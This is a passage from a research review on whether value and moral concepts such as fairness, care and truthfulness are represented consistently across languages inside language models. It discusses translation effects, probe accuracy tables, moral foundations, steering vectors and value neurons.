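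In the most relevant test, simple classifiers used the LaBSE vectors to detect each foundation in the English posts and in the Polish ones. Their score was the AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a post with the foundation higher than a post without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
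| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small everywhere, though somewhat larger within particular groups of posts. The largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. Even in English, the classifiers did little better than guessing on a set of tweets collected for hate speech research, so the small gaps there are not evidence about the effect of translation.

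Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to a real difference in how Polish speakers express it. But every post is a translation from English that keeps its English label, so the data can't support that explanation over a simpler one, which is that translation blurs remarks about authority more than remarks about care. Skórski proposes to settle the matter by having trained Polish speakers label a sample.

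Reading the translations by hand also revealed shifts in tone. In one post, the neutral phrase "sleeping with her" became a much cruder Polish verb. Such a shift should hardly affect the detection of care or loyalty, but it could greatly affect a toxicity vector, which depends on how rude a text is.

This result makes it unlikely that translation destroys the moral content of French or Spanish sentences. It is weaker evidence about Chichewa, because Polish has plenty of text and because a 2026 language model with instructions about slang differs from the translator Xu and colleagues used. The classifier test measures recognition accuracy rather than cross-lingual consistency. It shows that people can still build a fairness detector from translated posts, but not whether translation changes the concept's direction inside a language model.

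### Whether "fair" has a translation

Some moral words may have no accurate translation. The linguist Wierzbicka, in *English* (2006), argues that "fair" has no equivalent in any other language, including her native Polish. She analyzes meanings by restating them in very simple words, such as "good", "bad" and "people". On her account, "that's not fair" assumes that people who want to do things together accept certain limits, because some kinds of act would be bad for the others. The speaker claims that someone has done such an act and that other people could therefore tell them, "you can't do things like this".

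Wierzbicka's evidence is mostly about where English speakers use the word "fair" and where they don't. A king can be just and a teacher can be fair, but it sounds odd to call a modern teacher just. In her account, justice implies that some people stand above others and decide what happens to them, while fairness implies that everyone is bound by the same rules. Fairness also differs from equal treatment, since people can call the father of an only child strict but fair. And in a market where sellers haggle and quote every buyer a different price, complaining that a price is unfair would be misplaced, because buyer and seller haven't agreed to any common rule about prices.

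Translators can hide such differences. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of things that were not *juste*, and they mentioned cheating at games and unequal slices of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. His English translator wrote "not fair", although an English-speaking child would be unlikely to call breaking a cup unfair. Wierzbicka thinks English-speaking scholars assume fairness is a human universal because the word is so familiar to them, and she cites its inclusion in a well-known list of human universals.

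Mark Liberman, another linguist, collected several replies in *No word for fair?*, a January 2009 post on the blog Language Log. The journalist James Surowiecki pointed out that English has no single word for the German *Schadenfreude*, yet Americans take pleasure in other people's failures. He also cited the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People in many countries reject low offers. The economist Bart Wilson, who had taken up Wierzbicka's argument, answered that average offers range from 48% of the sum in some cultures to 26% in others. But he also reported a range of 44% to 28% within the United States, depending on how experimenters set up the game, so the variation between cultures may have nothing to do with words.

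Liberman found no evidence that the language people speak affects how they play. He also questioned Wierzbicka's history of "fair play", citing figurative uses by fifteenth-century poets about a hundred years before her earliest examples. He doubted that the number of meanings a word has reveals much about its speakers' thinking, since "fair" can also mean considerable, as in "a fair amount".

Speakers of other languages disagreed in the comments on Language Log. One Swede said that *rättvis* means exactly "fair". Another pointed out that the related noun means "justice", which made the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" hard to translate into Swedish. His translator chose "justice as reasonableness". A Slovenian speaker offered *pošten* for "fair" and a separate word for "just", which is a direct counterexample if he is right. But he added that Slovenian children shout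 "To ni fer!", using a word borrowed from English or German.

Wierzbicka's claim is better supported for the word "fair" than for the concept. Few moral words have exactly the same range of uses in two languages, and "fair" is plausibly hard to translate. But Polish speakers may still be able to recognize what English speakers call unfair. The Skórski experiment gives a small illustration, since the fairness classifiers lost little performance in Polish, which by her account has no word for "fair". Their largest loss in any single group of posts was 0.038, for the tweets about Hurricane Sandy. However, the annotators' category is much broader than the English word and covers justice, rights and cheating. English speakers don't agree on what is fair either, and a guide to political keywords from the University of Pittsburgh describes the word's meaning as "notoriously slippery".

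Wierzbicka's objection applies less to the vectors of Xu and colleagues than to methods that put the moral word itself into the text, such as a prompt asking how much fairness a sentence contains, or a dictionary of moral words. Their fairness pairs don't depend on the word "fair", and they use words like "mother", "kitchen" and "yard", which have ordinary translations. But the stereotypes may not carry over. StereoSet's examples of race, religion and profession reflect associations that English speakers have, and a correct translation into Telugu may describe a group about which Telugu speakers have no such belief. The pair then no longer contrasts a stereotype with its opposite, and a low score would not indicate a flaw in the model.

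### What text by native speakers would add

Pairs that native speakers write and label would avoid traces of English wording and could include concepts and examples that English lacks. But their content would vary more across languages than that of translated pairs, which is nearly the same in every language. Swahili speakers asked for examples of unfairness would write about different people and situations than English speakers would, so a low cosine between the Swahili and English vectors could come from the difference in subject matter.

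Researchers could separate these effects by translating the English pairs into Swahili, as before, and also translating pairs written by Swahili speakers into English. If the English and Swahili vectors match equally well for both sets, the language of the original makes little difference. Researchers could also compare vectors from two sets of pairs written by different groups of English speakers to measure how far a vector moves when only the examples change.

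Few labeled examples of moral language were written by people in languages other than English. Skórski reports that moral labels exist almost exclusively for English text, and that nobody has released a labeled collection for any Slavic language. Xu and colleagues built all their non-English vectors from translations, and Scherbakov and colleagues used stories in five languages that language models had generated. Chinese would be the easiest place to start, because members of Xu's group have helped build CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgment, and CBBQ, a Chinese test of social bias. Researchers could compare a fairness vector built from Chinese examples of bias with one built from the translated StereoSet pairs in the same model.

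## How well seven value concepts carry over between sixteen languages

Most of the direct evidence on value concepts in smaller languages comes from one experiment, published by Xu and colleagues in November 2024. They measured the seven concepts in 16 languages and nine models, using three sizes each of Llama-2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ dates from 2022 and the other two families from 2023, so these are early results from models much weaker than those of 2026.

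No model family is known to have been trained on all 16 languages. The published breakdown of Llama-2's training data lists 12 of them and omits Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the main language of Malawi. BLOOMZ's lists a different 12 and omits Japanese, Korean, Finnish and Hungarian. Qwen's technical report mentions only English and Chinese. Xu and colleagues guessed that Qwen was also trained on ten of the others, because the value concepts were easy to read from the model in those languages. The guess is plausible, but because it infers training from readability, Qwen can't be used as evidence that training on a language makes value concepts readable in it.

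### Accuracy by concept and language

The table gives recognition accuracy, in percent, for two models with about 7 billion parameters each. It shows separate averages for the 12 languages on Llama-2's list and the four missing from it.

| Concept | Llama-2-chat-7B, 12 listed languages | Llama-2-chat-7B, 4 missing languages | Llama-2-chat-7B, all 16 | BLOOMZ-7B1, English | BLOOMZ-7B1, Chichewa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
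| Harmfulness | 100.0 | about 95 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Toxicity | 95.8 | 73.6 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| Deontology | 88.2 | 64.5 | 82.3 | 91.5 | 73.4 |
| Truthfulness | 83.4 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 84.1 | 74.7 |
| Commonsense morality | 85.8 | 58.7 | 79.0 | 91.7 | 69.1 |
| Utilitarianism | 72.1 | 53.6 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 61.8 |
| Fairness | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 65.4 |

Among the languages in the training data, scores often vary more by concept than by language. In English alone, Llama-2-chat-7B's scores range from 77.3% for utilitarianism to 100% for harmfulness. Across all 12 listed languages, its scores stay between 93.3% and 98.4% for toxicity and between 81.2% and 86.4% for truthfulness. Deontology varies more, from 97.5% in English to 81.4% in Hungarian.

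Models sometimes do better in other languages than in English, even though all the pairs were originally in English. Llama-2-chat-7B ordered 86.4% of the truthfulness pairs correctly in French and 84.5% in English. BLOOMZ-7B1 scored 92.0% on deontology in both Spanish and Portuguese, slightly higher than in English. Gaps of a point or two could easily be chance, but they show that a major language other than English need not be at a disadvantage.

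The narrow spread for truthfulness resembles a later finding about models' answers. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA, the source of the truthfulness pairs, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The models they tested gave the most truthful answers in English and the least truthful in Basque, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. Across languages, the models also did better on questions about universal knowledge than on questions that depend on a place or time. This fits the suspicion that a truthfulness score partly measures which facts a model can recall in a language.

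How well BLOOMZ-7B1's performance carries over from English to Chichewa depends on the concept. Guessing gives 50%, so the comparison here uses each score's margin above 50%. The Chichewa margin is 96% of the English margin for harmfulness, 78% for toxicity, 72% for truthfulness, 59% for fairness, 56% for deontology, 46% for commonsense morality and 44% for utilitarianism. A model can often recognize a toxic text from one swear word, but to order two commonsense morality texts that share most of their words, it has to work out what the narrator did. The concepts with the largest losses therefore seem to be those that require understanding a whole sentence, and the model's weak Chichewa may explain the losses better than a missing idea of right and wrong. Fairness doesn't fit this explanation neatly, though its English margin was small to begin with.

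### What the 65% bar lets through

Xu and colleagues conclude that all nine models encode value concepts in every language in their training data, because average accuracy exceeds 65% even for the smallest BLOOMZ model in Chichewa. In that case, accuracy averages about 68% over the seven concepts, but only about 63% without harmfulness, where it was 94.2%. Accuracy for commonsense morality, fairness and utilitarianism is below 65% for each. The conclusion still holds for most concepts in most languages.

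The bar also doesn't separate languages a model has learned from languages it apparently hasn't. Llama-2-chat-7B averages about 67% in Chichewa and 70% in Swahili, neither of which is on its list. Here too harmfulness raises the average. In Chichewa, the model ordered 94.2% of the harmfulness pairs correctly but only 53.6% of the utilitarianism pairs. If it can barely tell which of two events in Chichewa is more pleasant, it probably didn't understand the requests well either. Loanwords, numbers, punctuation or length may have been enough to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones, since the two groups differ in subject and often in form in this dataset.

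*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a check that would help here, which is to compare results from hidden states with those of a classifier that uses only short sequences of words and has no access to the model. In one example, the classifier was trained on true and false statements about cities and scored 50% when judging negated statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in two Llama-2 models in 2023 scored 96% and 99% on the same task, so surface wording can't explain their success. For harmfulness in Chichewa, the score from wording alone is probably well above 50%, and the 94.2% should be compared with that score.

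### Languages missing from the training data

Llama-2-chat-7B scores above chance for every concept in all four languages missing from its list, though sometimes only just. Part of this is luck, since Xu and colleagues report the best of 32 layers. If the layers were independent, luck alone would take the best layer to about 51.5% on the 4,564 test pairs for utilitarianism and about 54% on the 758 pairs for commonsense morality. The model scored 52.5% to 55.3% on utilitarianism and 57.2% to 60.8% on commonsense morality, slightly more than luck would explain. Its toxicity scores, 69% to 81%, are far higher than luck would explain.

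Xu and colleagues suggest that the models carry over what they learned in other languages. BLOOMZ-7B1's results in the four languages missing from its list of training languages are good evidence for this. On commonsense morality it scored 78.7% in Japanese, 63.4% in Korean, 57.5% in Hungarian and 56.5% in Finnish. The Japanese score was almost ten points higher than the score in Chichewa, which was in the training data. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, and Chinese makes up 16% of the BLOOMZ training data. Korean also has many words of Chinese origin but spells them in its own alphabet, so the connection isn't visible in the text. The Cantonese result from Körner and colleagues probably has a similar cause.

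A language missing from a published list may still be present in the training text, because web pages often mix languages and software that sorts text by language makes mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), cited by Körner and colleagues, argued that this contamination helps explain why models trained on English work in other languages. Nobody outside Meta can check how much Swahili was in Llama-2's training text, but that text had two trillion tokens, so even a 0.001% share would be 20 million tokens.

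Even small amounts of text in a language could matter. Chichewa is a tiny part of the BLOOMZ data, yet BLOOMZ-7B1 beats Llama-2-chat-7B in Chichewa on all seven concepts, by 4 to 11 points. Much of that lead may come from Swahili, a related language with about 200 times as much text in the same data. Contamination and transfer are hard to tell apart here, and they probably work together, because a little text in a language gives the model something to connect to what it has learned from other languages.

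### Where in the model the languages agree

Xu and colleagues also tracked the concepts across layers in the eight languages that Llama-2 and BLOOMZ share: English, French, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Catalan and Indonesian. Concept recognition and the cosine similarity between languages both peaked in the middle layers. The similarity was lower near the input and the output.

Values are low in the first layers because the concept vector comes from the hidden state of a text's last token, which has absorbed little of the rest of the sentence by then. The vector therefore depends heavily on how sentences happen to end in each language. Values are low in the last layers because the model is preparing to produce the next token, which has to belong to a particular language. In the layers between, the state can represent the sentence's meaning in a way that depends less on its wording.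 Wu and colleagues and Harrasse and colleagues saw the same rise and fall for ordinary text. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes later research similarly, describing shared representations for reasoning and language-specific behavior in the later layers.

Value concepts are easiest to read from the models' middle layers, where the cosine similarity between languages also peaks, but this doesn't prove that a shared representation makes them easier to read. Noise lowers the cosine wherever a concept is hard to read, so similarity could peak in the middle layers only because the measurements are cleanest there. Splitting the training pairs in half and comparing the two resulting vectors from the same language at each layer would show how much of the similarity curve comes from noise.

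The curves also leave out the languages for which the answer is least certain. Indonesian and Catalan have small shares of the Llama-2 data, but both have far more text in the BLOOMZ data than Tamil, Telugu, Swahili or Chichewa. A model's vocabulary probably splits Telugu words into many tokens, so the model might need more layers to assemble the meaning of a Telugu sentence. The peak for Telugu might then come later or be lower.

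### Related languages and the effect of grouping

In BLOOMZ-7B1, the vectors for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa are the least similar to those of other languages. But Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian languages of southern India, closely resemble each other, as do Swahili and Chichewa, both Niger-Congo languages. Xu and colleagues report low similarity between the two Dravidian languages and the rest, including Swahili and Chichewa, which suggests that a shortage of text does not simply make all weak languages look alike. Shared ancestry may explain the resemblance within each pair. Contact may also explain it, since the speakers of each pair live in the same part of the world and their languages have borrowed from the same sources.

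To test for a general link, Xu and colleagues used lang2vec, a collection of data on the world's languages, to score how similar two languages are in ancestry, grammar, location and sounds. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the cosine between the languages' concept vectors. Over all pairs of languages there was almost no correlation. When they grouped the pairs by the amount of training text, calculated the correlation within each group and averaged the results, a clear link appeared:

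| Kind of similarity | Llama-2-chat-7B, all pairs | Llama-2-chat-7B, grouped | Range over nine models, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Grammar | −0.12 | 0.63 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| Location | −0.25 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Sounds | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.29 to 0.24 |

The jump from −0.04 to 0.77 comes from treating pairs that include English separately from the rest. The 12 languages in Llama-2's training data make 66 pairs, of which 11 include English. Llama-2's English vectors lie somewhat apart from all the others, so English and French have a lower cosine than their shared ancestry would suggest, while unrelated languages such as Finnish and Korean can have a higher one. This hides any effect of ancestry in a single calculation over all 66 pairs. Separating the pairs lets a researcher test whether French is closer to English than Korean is and, among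 the other 55 pairs, whether Spanish is closer to Portuguese than to Hungarian.

The grouped figure is still much less certain than it looks. A correlation of 0.77 from 11 independent observations has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.94. The 11 English pairs aren't independent, because they all contain the same English vectors, so any oddity in those vectors affects every pair. Averaging over groups also gives this small group as much influence as a larger one.

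The English pairs also can't isolate the effect of ancestry. English has only four relatives among the other 11 languages, the Romance languages French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan. The correlation within this group therefore measures whether those four have higher cosines with English than the remaining seven do. They might well have higher cosines for reasons other than ancestry, since English shares a lot of vocabulary with them and Google Translate probably handles them better than it handles Finnish or Korean.

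Xu and colleagues also tested for high similarity between related languages on the same data in which they had first noticed it, which weakens the test. Their language groups for Qwen depend on a guess about which languages were in its training data. They list Indonesian as Indo-European in one place and, correctly, as Austronesian in another, but this error shouldn't affect the correlations if the ancestry scores came straight from lang2vec.

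However, the grouped correlations for ancestry and grammar are positive in all nine models. These aren't nine independent tests, since the models use the same translations and models within a family have similar training data, but pure noise would be unlikely to make every correlation positive. The most likely explanation is that related languages have more similar value vectors even after accounting for the amount of text, though these data can't show precisely how much more similar. A regression over all 66 pairs, with both relatedness and the amount of text as variables, would avoid having to choose groups. Repeating it with one language left out at a time would show whether the result depends on a few languages.

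### Why transfer runs mostly one way

In Llama-2-chat-7B and Qwen-chat-7B, vectors from the dominant languages often do at least as well in a smaller language as that language's own vector, but vectors from smaller languages rarely do so in the dominant ones. Xu and colleagues counted these successful transfers among the eight languages that Llama-2 shares with BLOOMZ. In Llama-2-chat-7B, none of the seven other vectors matched the English vector on English pairs. One succeeded in each of Chinese, Portuguese and Vietnamese, two in each of French and Spanish, four in Catalan and six in Indonesian, which has the smallest share of the training data among the eight.

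The test favors this pattern because a weak vector is easier to match than a strong one. Xu and colleagues reply that accuracy can't fully explain the pattern, because vectors from the more accurate language often fail too.

The paper's best counterexample is English in BLOOMZ-7B1. That model recognizes the concepts most accurately in English, so the rule should make English the hardest language to match. Yet the vectors of all seven other languages succeeded on English pairs, and the English vector had trouble transferring to other languages. Accuracy alone can't explain this. A borrowed vector can beat the local one because an average difference isn't the best possible classifier, and a translated set of pairs may happen to give a slightly better average. The wins may also be tiny, since the rule counts a lead of a fraction of a point as a success.

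One-way transfer could occur even if the model has a single concept shared by all languages. Suppose each language's vector is the shared direction plus some noise, with more noise for languages the model knows less well. The English vector would then estimate the shared direction more accurately than the Indonesian vector. It would order English pairs better, and might order Indonesian pairs better too. If the model had separate concepts for each language, vectors would transfer poorly in both directions. The asymmetry therefore shows that some languages provide better vectors than others, not that the model has separate moral concepts for small languages.

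### Evidence from newer models

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that repeats this design on models released in 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies cover parts of it, mostly in widely spoken languages.

The closest study is by a different group of researchers, based mainly in Beijing (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Same Values, Different Languages?* covers 12 Chinese social values, including equality, the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. For each value, a language model wrote dilemmas set in contemporary China, in which one action upholds the value and another sacrifices it, often for personal gain. Student reviewers discarded the poor ones, leaving 14,400 dilemmas, and language students checked the translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The value vectors are again average differences between hidden states.

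The researchers added the Chinese vectors to a model's hidden states while it judged the dilemmas in the other five languages. In all five, the model then agreed more strongly with the actions that uphold the values. The researchers cautiously call this partial sharing of value representations across languages. This steering result is stronger evidence than recognition accuracy, but a vector that made the model more agreeable in general would also raise the agreement score. *Same Values, Different Languages?* includes no low-resource languages, so it can't confirm or overturn the results for Chichewa.

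Newer evidence on truthfulness comes from Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes on pure Hindi or pure English in three models and tested them on Hinglish. The probes scored between 0.876 and 0.991 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they scored no more than 0.05 below a probe trained on Hinglish. The Hindi probes transferred more reliably than the English ones in every model, although Hindi has far less text online. Hinglish usually follows Hindi grammar, so similarity to the target language may have mattered more here than the amount of training text.

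The study with the least agreement between languages concerns emotion. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) looked for a direction from unpleasant to pleasant feelings, which is close to what the utilitarianism pairs measure. The cosine was 0.47 between English and Spanish and only 0.16 between English and French. Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.95 between English and French in Llama-2-chat-7B. But the 2026 study derived its direction from only nine stories. Scherbakov and colleagues used about as few examples and got cosines below 0.5 even between two vectors for the same concept, so noise could account for the Spanish figure. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the French figure, which is a reason to measure the similarity again, with many more examples, before assuming that 0.95 is typical of newer models.

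## What moral scores, moral foundations and value neurons add

The similarity between two languages' vectors may depend partly on how researchers build them, so studies that used other methods are a useful check. Some score actions on a scale from wrong to right, some sort sentences into moral foundations, and one looks for individual neurons that respond to a value. They cover fewer languages than Xu and colleagues did, but one compared a multilingual model with models each trained on a single language, and another took its Chinese examples from a Chinese source instead of translating English ones.

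### A single axis from wrong to right

The earliest of these studies used encoders, which turn a sentence into one list of numbers but don't write text. Schramowski and colleagues had reported in 2022 that an English encoder places actions along an axis that roughly matches people's moral ratings. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds in Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese.

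The method, MoralDirection, starts with verbs for actions that people view positively or negatively. The researcher puts each verb into ten template questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averages the encoder's outputs. Because the questions differ only in the verb, the averages should differ mainly in how good or bad the action is. Principal component analysis of these averages gives the moral axis, which the researcher rescales so that the starting verbs lie between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good). Any other phrase's score is its position on the axis.

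At first the method failed on XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. When the researchers averaged its hidden states over a sentence's tokens, the correlation with human ratings was between −0.30 and 0.10 in all five languages. The method worked after they trained the encoder further on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one implies the other. They did not use an existing version of XLM-R trained on sentences and their translations, because that training makes the representations of translations more similar and could have created the similarity they wanted to study.

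Five monolingual encoders, one per language, received the same further training. The table shows how strongly the moral scores correlated with human ratings, and how strongly the scores from the two kinds of encoder correlated with each other.

| Correlation between | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R and human ratings | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
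| Monolingual encoder and human ratings | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R and monolingual encoder | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The researchers also correlated the scores between languages. Within XLM-R, the correlations ranged from 0.78 for Czech and Arabic to 0.95 for German and English. Between the monolingual encoders, they ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. Both sets average about 0.9 over the ten language pairs. The monolingual encoders are separate networks, so they can't share an internal concept, yet their scores correlated about as strongly as those within XLM-R. A high correlation therefore shows that actions are ranked similarly in two languages, but it isn't evidence that one model represents right and wrong in the same form in both.

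XLM-R shows some signs of languages affecting each other. German and Chinese scores were closer to the English ones in XLM-R (0.95 and 0.94) than in the monolingual encoders (0.89 and 0.91), which Hämmerl and colleagues suggest may be interference from English. Czech and Arabic scores agreed less with each other in XLM-R (0.78) than in the monolingual encoders (0.89). These two languages had the least training text of the five in XLM-R, at 4.4 and 5.4 gigabytes, while their monolingual encoders were trained on 80 and 24. The simplest explanation is that XLM-R had learned Czech and Arabic less well, not that it had picked up a moral disagreement between their speakers.

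The human ratings can't settle that question, because the survey behind them had no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The scores are also crude, because Hämmerl and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on individual words and mishandled negation. A phrase about not doing something terrible could get a bad score because it contained the word for the terrible act.

### Moral foundations in English and Chinese

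A single moral axis can't show whether a model represents loyalty similarly across languages but purity differently. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the five moral foundations separately in Llama-3.1 models. It concludes that English and Chinese have a shared but different moral subspace, meaning a set of directions in the model's hidden states.

Their sentences are based on two dictionaries of moral words, one English and one made for Chinese that includes ideas such as *ren* (benevolence) and filial piety. For each word, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote a neutral opening with a virtuous and a vicious ending. For example, after the opening "At the animal shelter," the narrator either volunteers to help the animals or ignores their needs. Gemini produced 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples, and people did not check them on a large scale.

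Hu and colleagues first trained a probe to sort sentences into ten classes, the virtue and the vice of each foundation. Its accuracy peaked at 65.6% for English, in layer 17, and at about 63% for Chinese, in layers 15 to 17. Guessing would give 10%, so the model's hidden states carry a lot of information about the foundations in both languages. Some of that information may be about vocabulary, since every target word appears in one of the sentences and a probe could learn to recognize words like "loyal" or "sacred".

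To compare the languages, they trained a separate probe for each of the ten classes in each language, and tested it on the other language. They focus on the gap between the two directions of transfer, which can be near zero either because both transfers work or because both fail. The classes fell into four groups:

| Transfer between English and Chinese | Classes |
|---|---|
| Good in both directions | Sanctity (vice) |
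| Better from Chinese to English | Care (virtue and vice), fairness (virtue), loyalty (vice) |
| Better from English to Chinese | Authority (virtue), sanctity (virtue) |
| Poor in both directions | Fairness (vice), loyalty (virtue), authority (vice) |

The "shared" part of the claim rests on this transfer and on accuracy peaking in similar layers. Only one of the ten classes, degradation (the opposite of sanctity in Moral Foundations Theory), transferred well in both directions. Six others transferred noticeably better in one direction, and the accuracy gaps that the researchers give in the text range from 0.22 to 0.30. These results support some overlap between the languages, but less than the word "shared" suggests.

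The evidence for "different" is the gaps and the three failures, which Hu and colleagues attribute to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Chinese probe for care works on English examples because *ren* is broader than the Western idea of avoiding harm, while the English probe doesn't capture the full range of *ren*. Differences in sample size can't fully explain these results, since the Chinese probes had more than twice as much data and still did worse than the English ones on two classes.

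However, this result may come mostly from differences between the two sets of sentences rather than from the model. Under the virtue of loyalty, the Chinese set includes an official who refuses bribes, which an English speaker would probably call honesty. Under the vice of authority, it includes someone leading a protest against a new policy, while the English set includes someone spreading heresies. An English loyalty probe that doesn't respond to the sentence about the official is correct by the English definition. The results show that the two dictionaries define the foundations differently, but not that the model would treat the same sentence differently in the two languages. Translating each set into the other language and repeating the test would separate these two explanations.

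A probe's fixed threshold could also produce a gap. The probe detects a concept when its score passes this threshold. If all Chinese hidden states are shifted slightly relative to English ones, the English probe may detect the concept too often in Chinese, and the Chinese probe too rarely in English. When the two classes differ in size, these errors reduce accuracy by different amounts, so transfer could look one-sided even though both languages use the same direction. Xu and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it only checks which of two texts in the same language scores higher.

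Hu and colleagues also computed a mean-difference vector for each foundation, from vice to virtue, and used it to steer the model. At the strongest positive setting, the share of responses that GPT-5 judged virtuous rose from 65% to 92% for care, but only from 58% to 61% for loyalty. They don't separate these results by language, so the steering results aren't further evidence for a shared subspace.

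The five moral foundation vectors seem to have a lot in common. Adding the fairness or loyalty vector also made the model's hidden states look more like the virtue of authority, and all five vectors made them look less like degradation. When the researchers had the model put the vectors into words, it described the authority vector as "Justice" and the sanctity vector as doing good and avoiding harm. These results are better explained if each vector encodes the same general distinction between good and bad, which probably also makes the value vectors of Xu and colleagues resemble each other. The researchers instead take the model's descriptions as confirmation that the vectors encode the right foundations.

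### How models organize the foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of moral foundations inside models. It covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Seven are base models, which have only been pretrained, and the other seven are the same models after further training to follow instructions.

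The researchers built their vectors from about 200 short scenarios per foundation. For their main test, they subtracted the average hidden state for scenarios that break only a social convention, which should remove whatever is common to all odd behavior. They checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with a foundation scored higher on the matching vector than the convention baseline did. In the base models, this worked for all 35 combinations of model and foundation. Authority was the easiest to separate and loyalty the hardest. The weakest combinations only just passed, though. The guaranteed minimum is an AUROC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5, and that is at the best layer for each combination.

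Base models already pass, so moral structure seems to come from pretraining rather than later training. Later training does change that structure, in ways that depend on the developer. It made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral-7B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a foundation's posts scored lower than the baseline in 33% of the layers, when they should have scored higher. This fell to 4% after later training.

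Yu and colleagues argue that the foundations are separate directions, and that this favors theories with several basic moral concerns over theories that reduce morality to harm. The comparison with social conventions can't support this argument by itself, because a single direction for serious wrongdoing could separate all five foundations from bad manners. Their work with sparse autoencoders is better evidence about structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, care splits into finer features, some responding to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, adding the ten features closest to a foundation's vector changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire more than adding the vector itself did.

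The scenarios and the Reddit posts are all in English, and Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings carry over to other languages. They compare models from Western and Chinese developers, but the Qwen models receive the same English text as the others, so this compares training methods and data, not languages. The study therefore describes well what could be shared between languages, but does not test whether it is shared.

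### Neurons that respond to a value

Directions spread a concept over thousands of numbers. In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons instead. They are a different group from the one that wrote *The Straight and Narrow*. Each layer of a language model has a part that expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers before compressing it again. Each number in the longer list is a neuron, and the researchers count it as active when it is above zero.

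They studied 12 Chinese social values, which *Same Values, Different Languages?* also studied later, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Mistral learned mainly from English text, while Qwen2.5 and InternLM3 are stronger in Chinese. For each value, GPT-4o-mini wrote 6,000 dilemmas in which one choice upholds the value and the other violates it, with a rationale for upholding it. The dilemmas exist in both English and Chinese.

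For each neuron, the researchers measured how often it was active on text about each value. They divided these 12 frequencies by their sum, which gives shares p₁ to p₁₂, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

A neuron active only for patriotism has an entropy of 0. One active equally often for only two values has an entropy of about 0.69, and one active equally often for all 12 has the maximum, about 2.48. The researchers kept the neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each to every value for which it was active often enough, so one neuron can belong to several values.

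As a test, the researchers set a value's neurons to zero and asked the model how strongly it supported each choice in new dilemmas. The targeted value was usually among the four whose support fell most. Comparing the values matters because switching off any large group of neurons might damage the model's answers in general. But with 12 values, any given value would be among those four a third of the time by chance.

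Hu and colleagues then counted the neurons that different values share. Justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily in both languages, and the general pattern was similar, but the overlaps were larger with Chinese text. They suggest that Chinese has richer semantics and a more flexible vocabulary, so processing it requires more neurons to be active together.

The study doesn't test this explanation, and a simpler one is that the researchers kept the most selective 1.5% of neurons for English but 2% for Chinese, which makes the Chinese sets about a third larger overall. The extra neurons are also the less selective ones, which tend to respond to several values and so add to the overlap. Switching off the neurons found with Chinese text also had larger effects. The researchers attribute this to a stronger signal from Chinese text about Chinese values, but the different cutoffs may explain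 it too.

Repeating the count with the same cutoff for both languages would show how much of the difference remains. If some remains, the researchers could run the same analysis on unrelated subjects such as cooking and sport. Richer semantics should increase the overlap for those subjects too, whereas an effect specific to Chinese values should not.

A more basic limit is that the overlap is between different values within one language. Justice and the rule of law could share many neurons in English and many in Chinese even if the English and Chinese neurons were entirely different. To test for a shared concept, researchers would have to count the neurons selected for justice in both languages, or switch off those found with Chinese text and see whether the model's support for justice falls in English.

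### Concept vectors from stories in five languages

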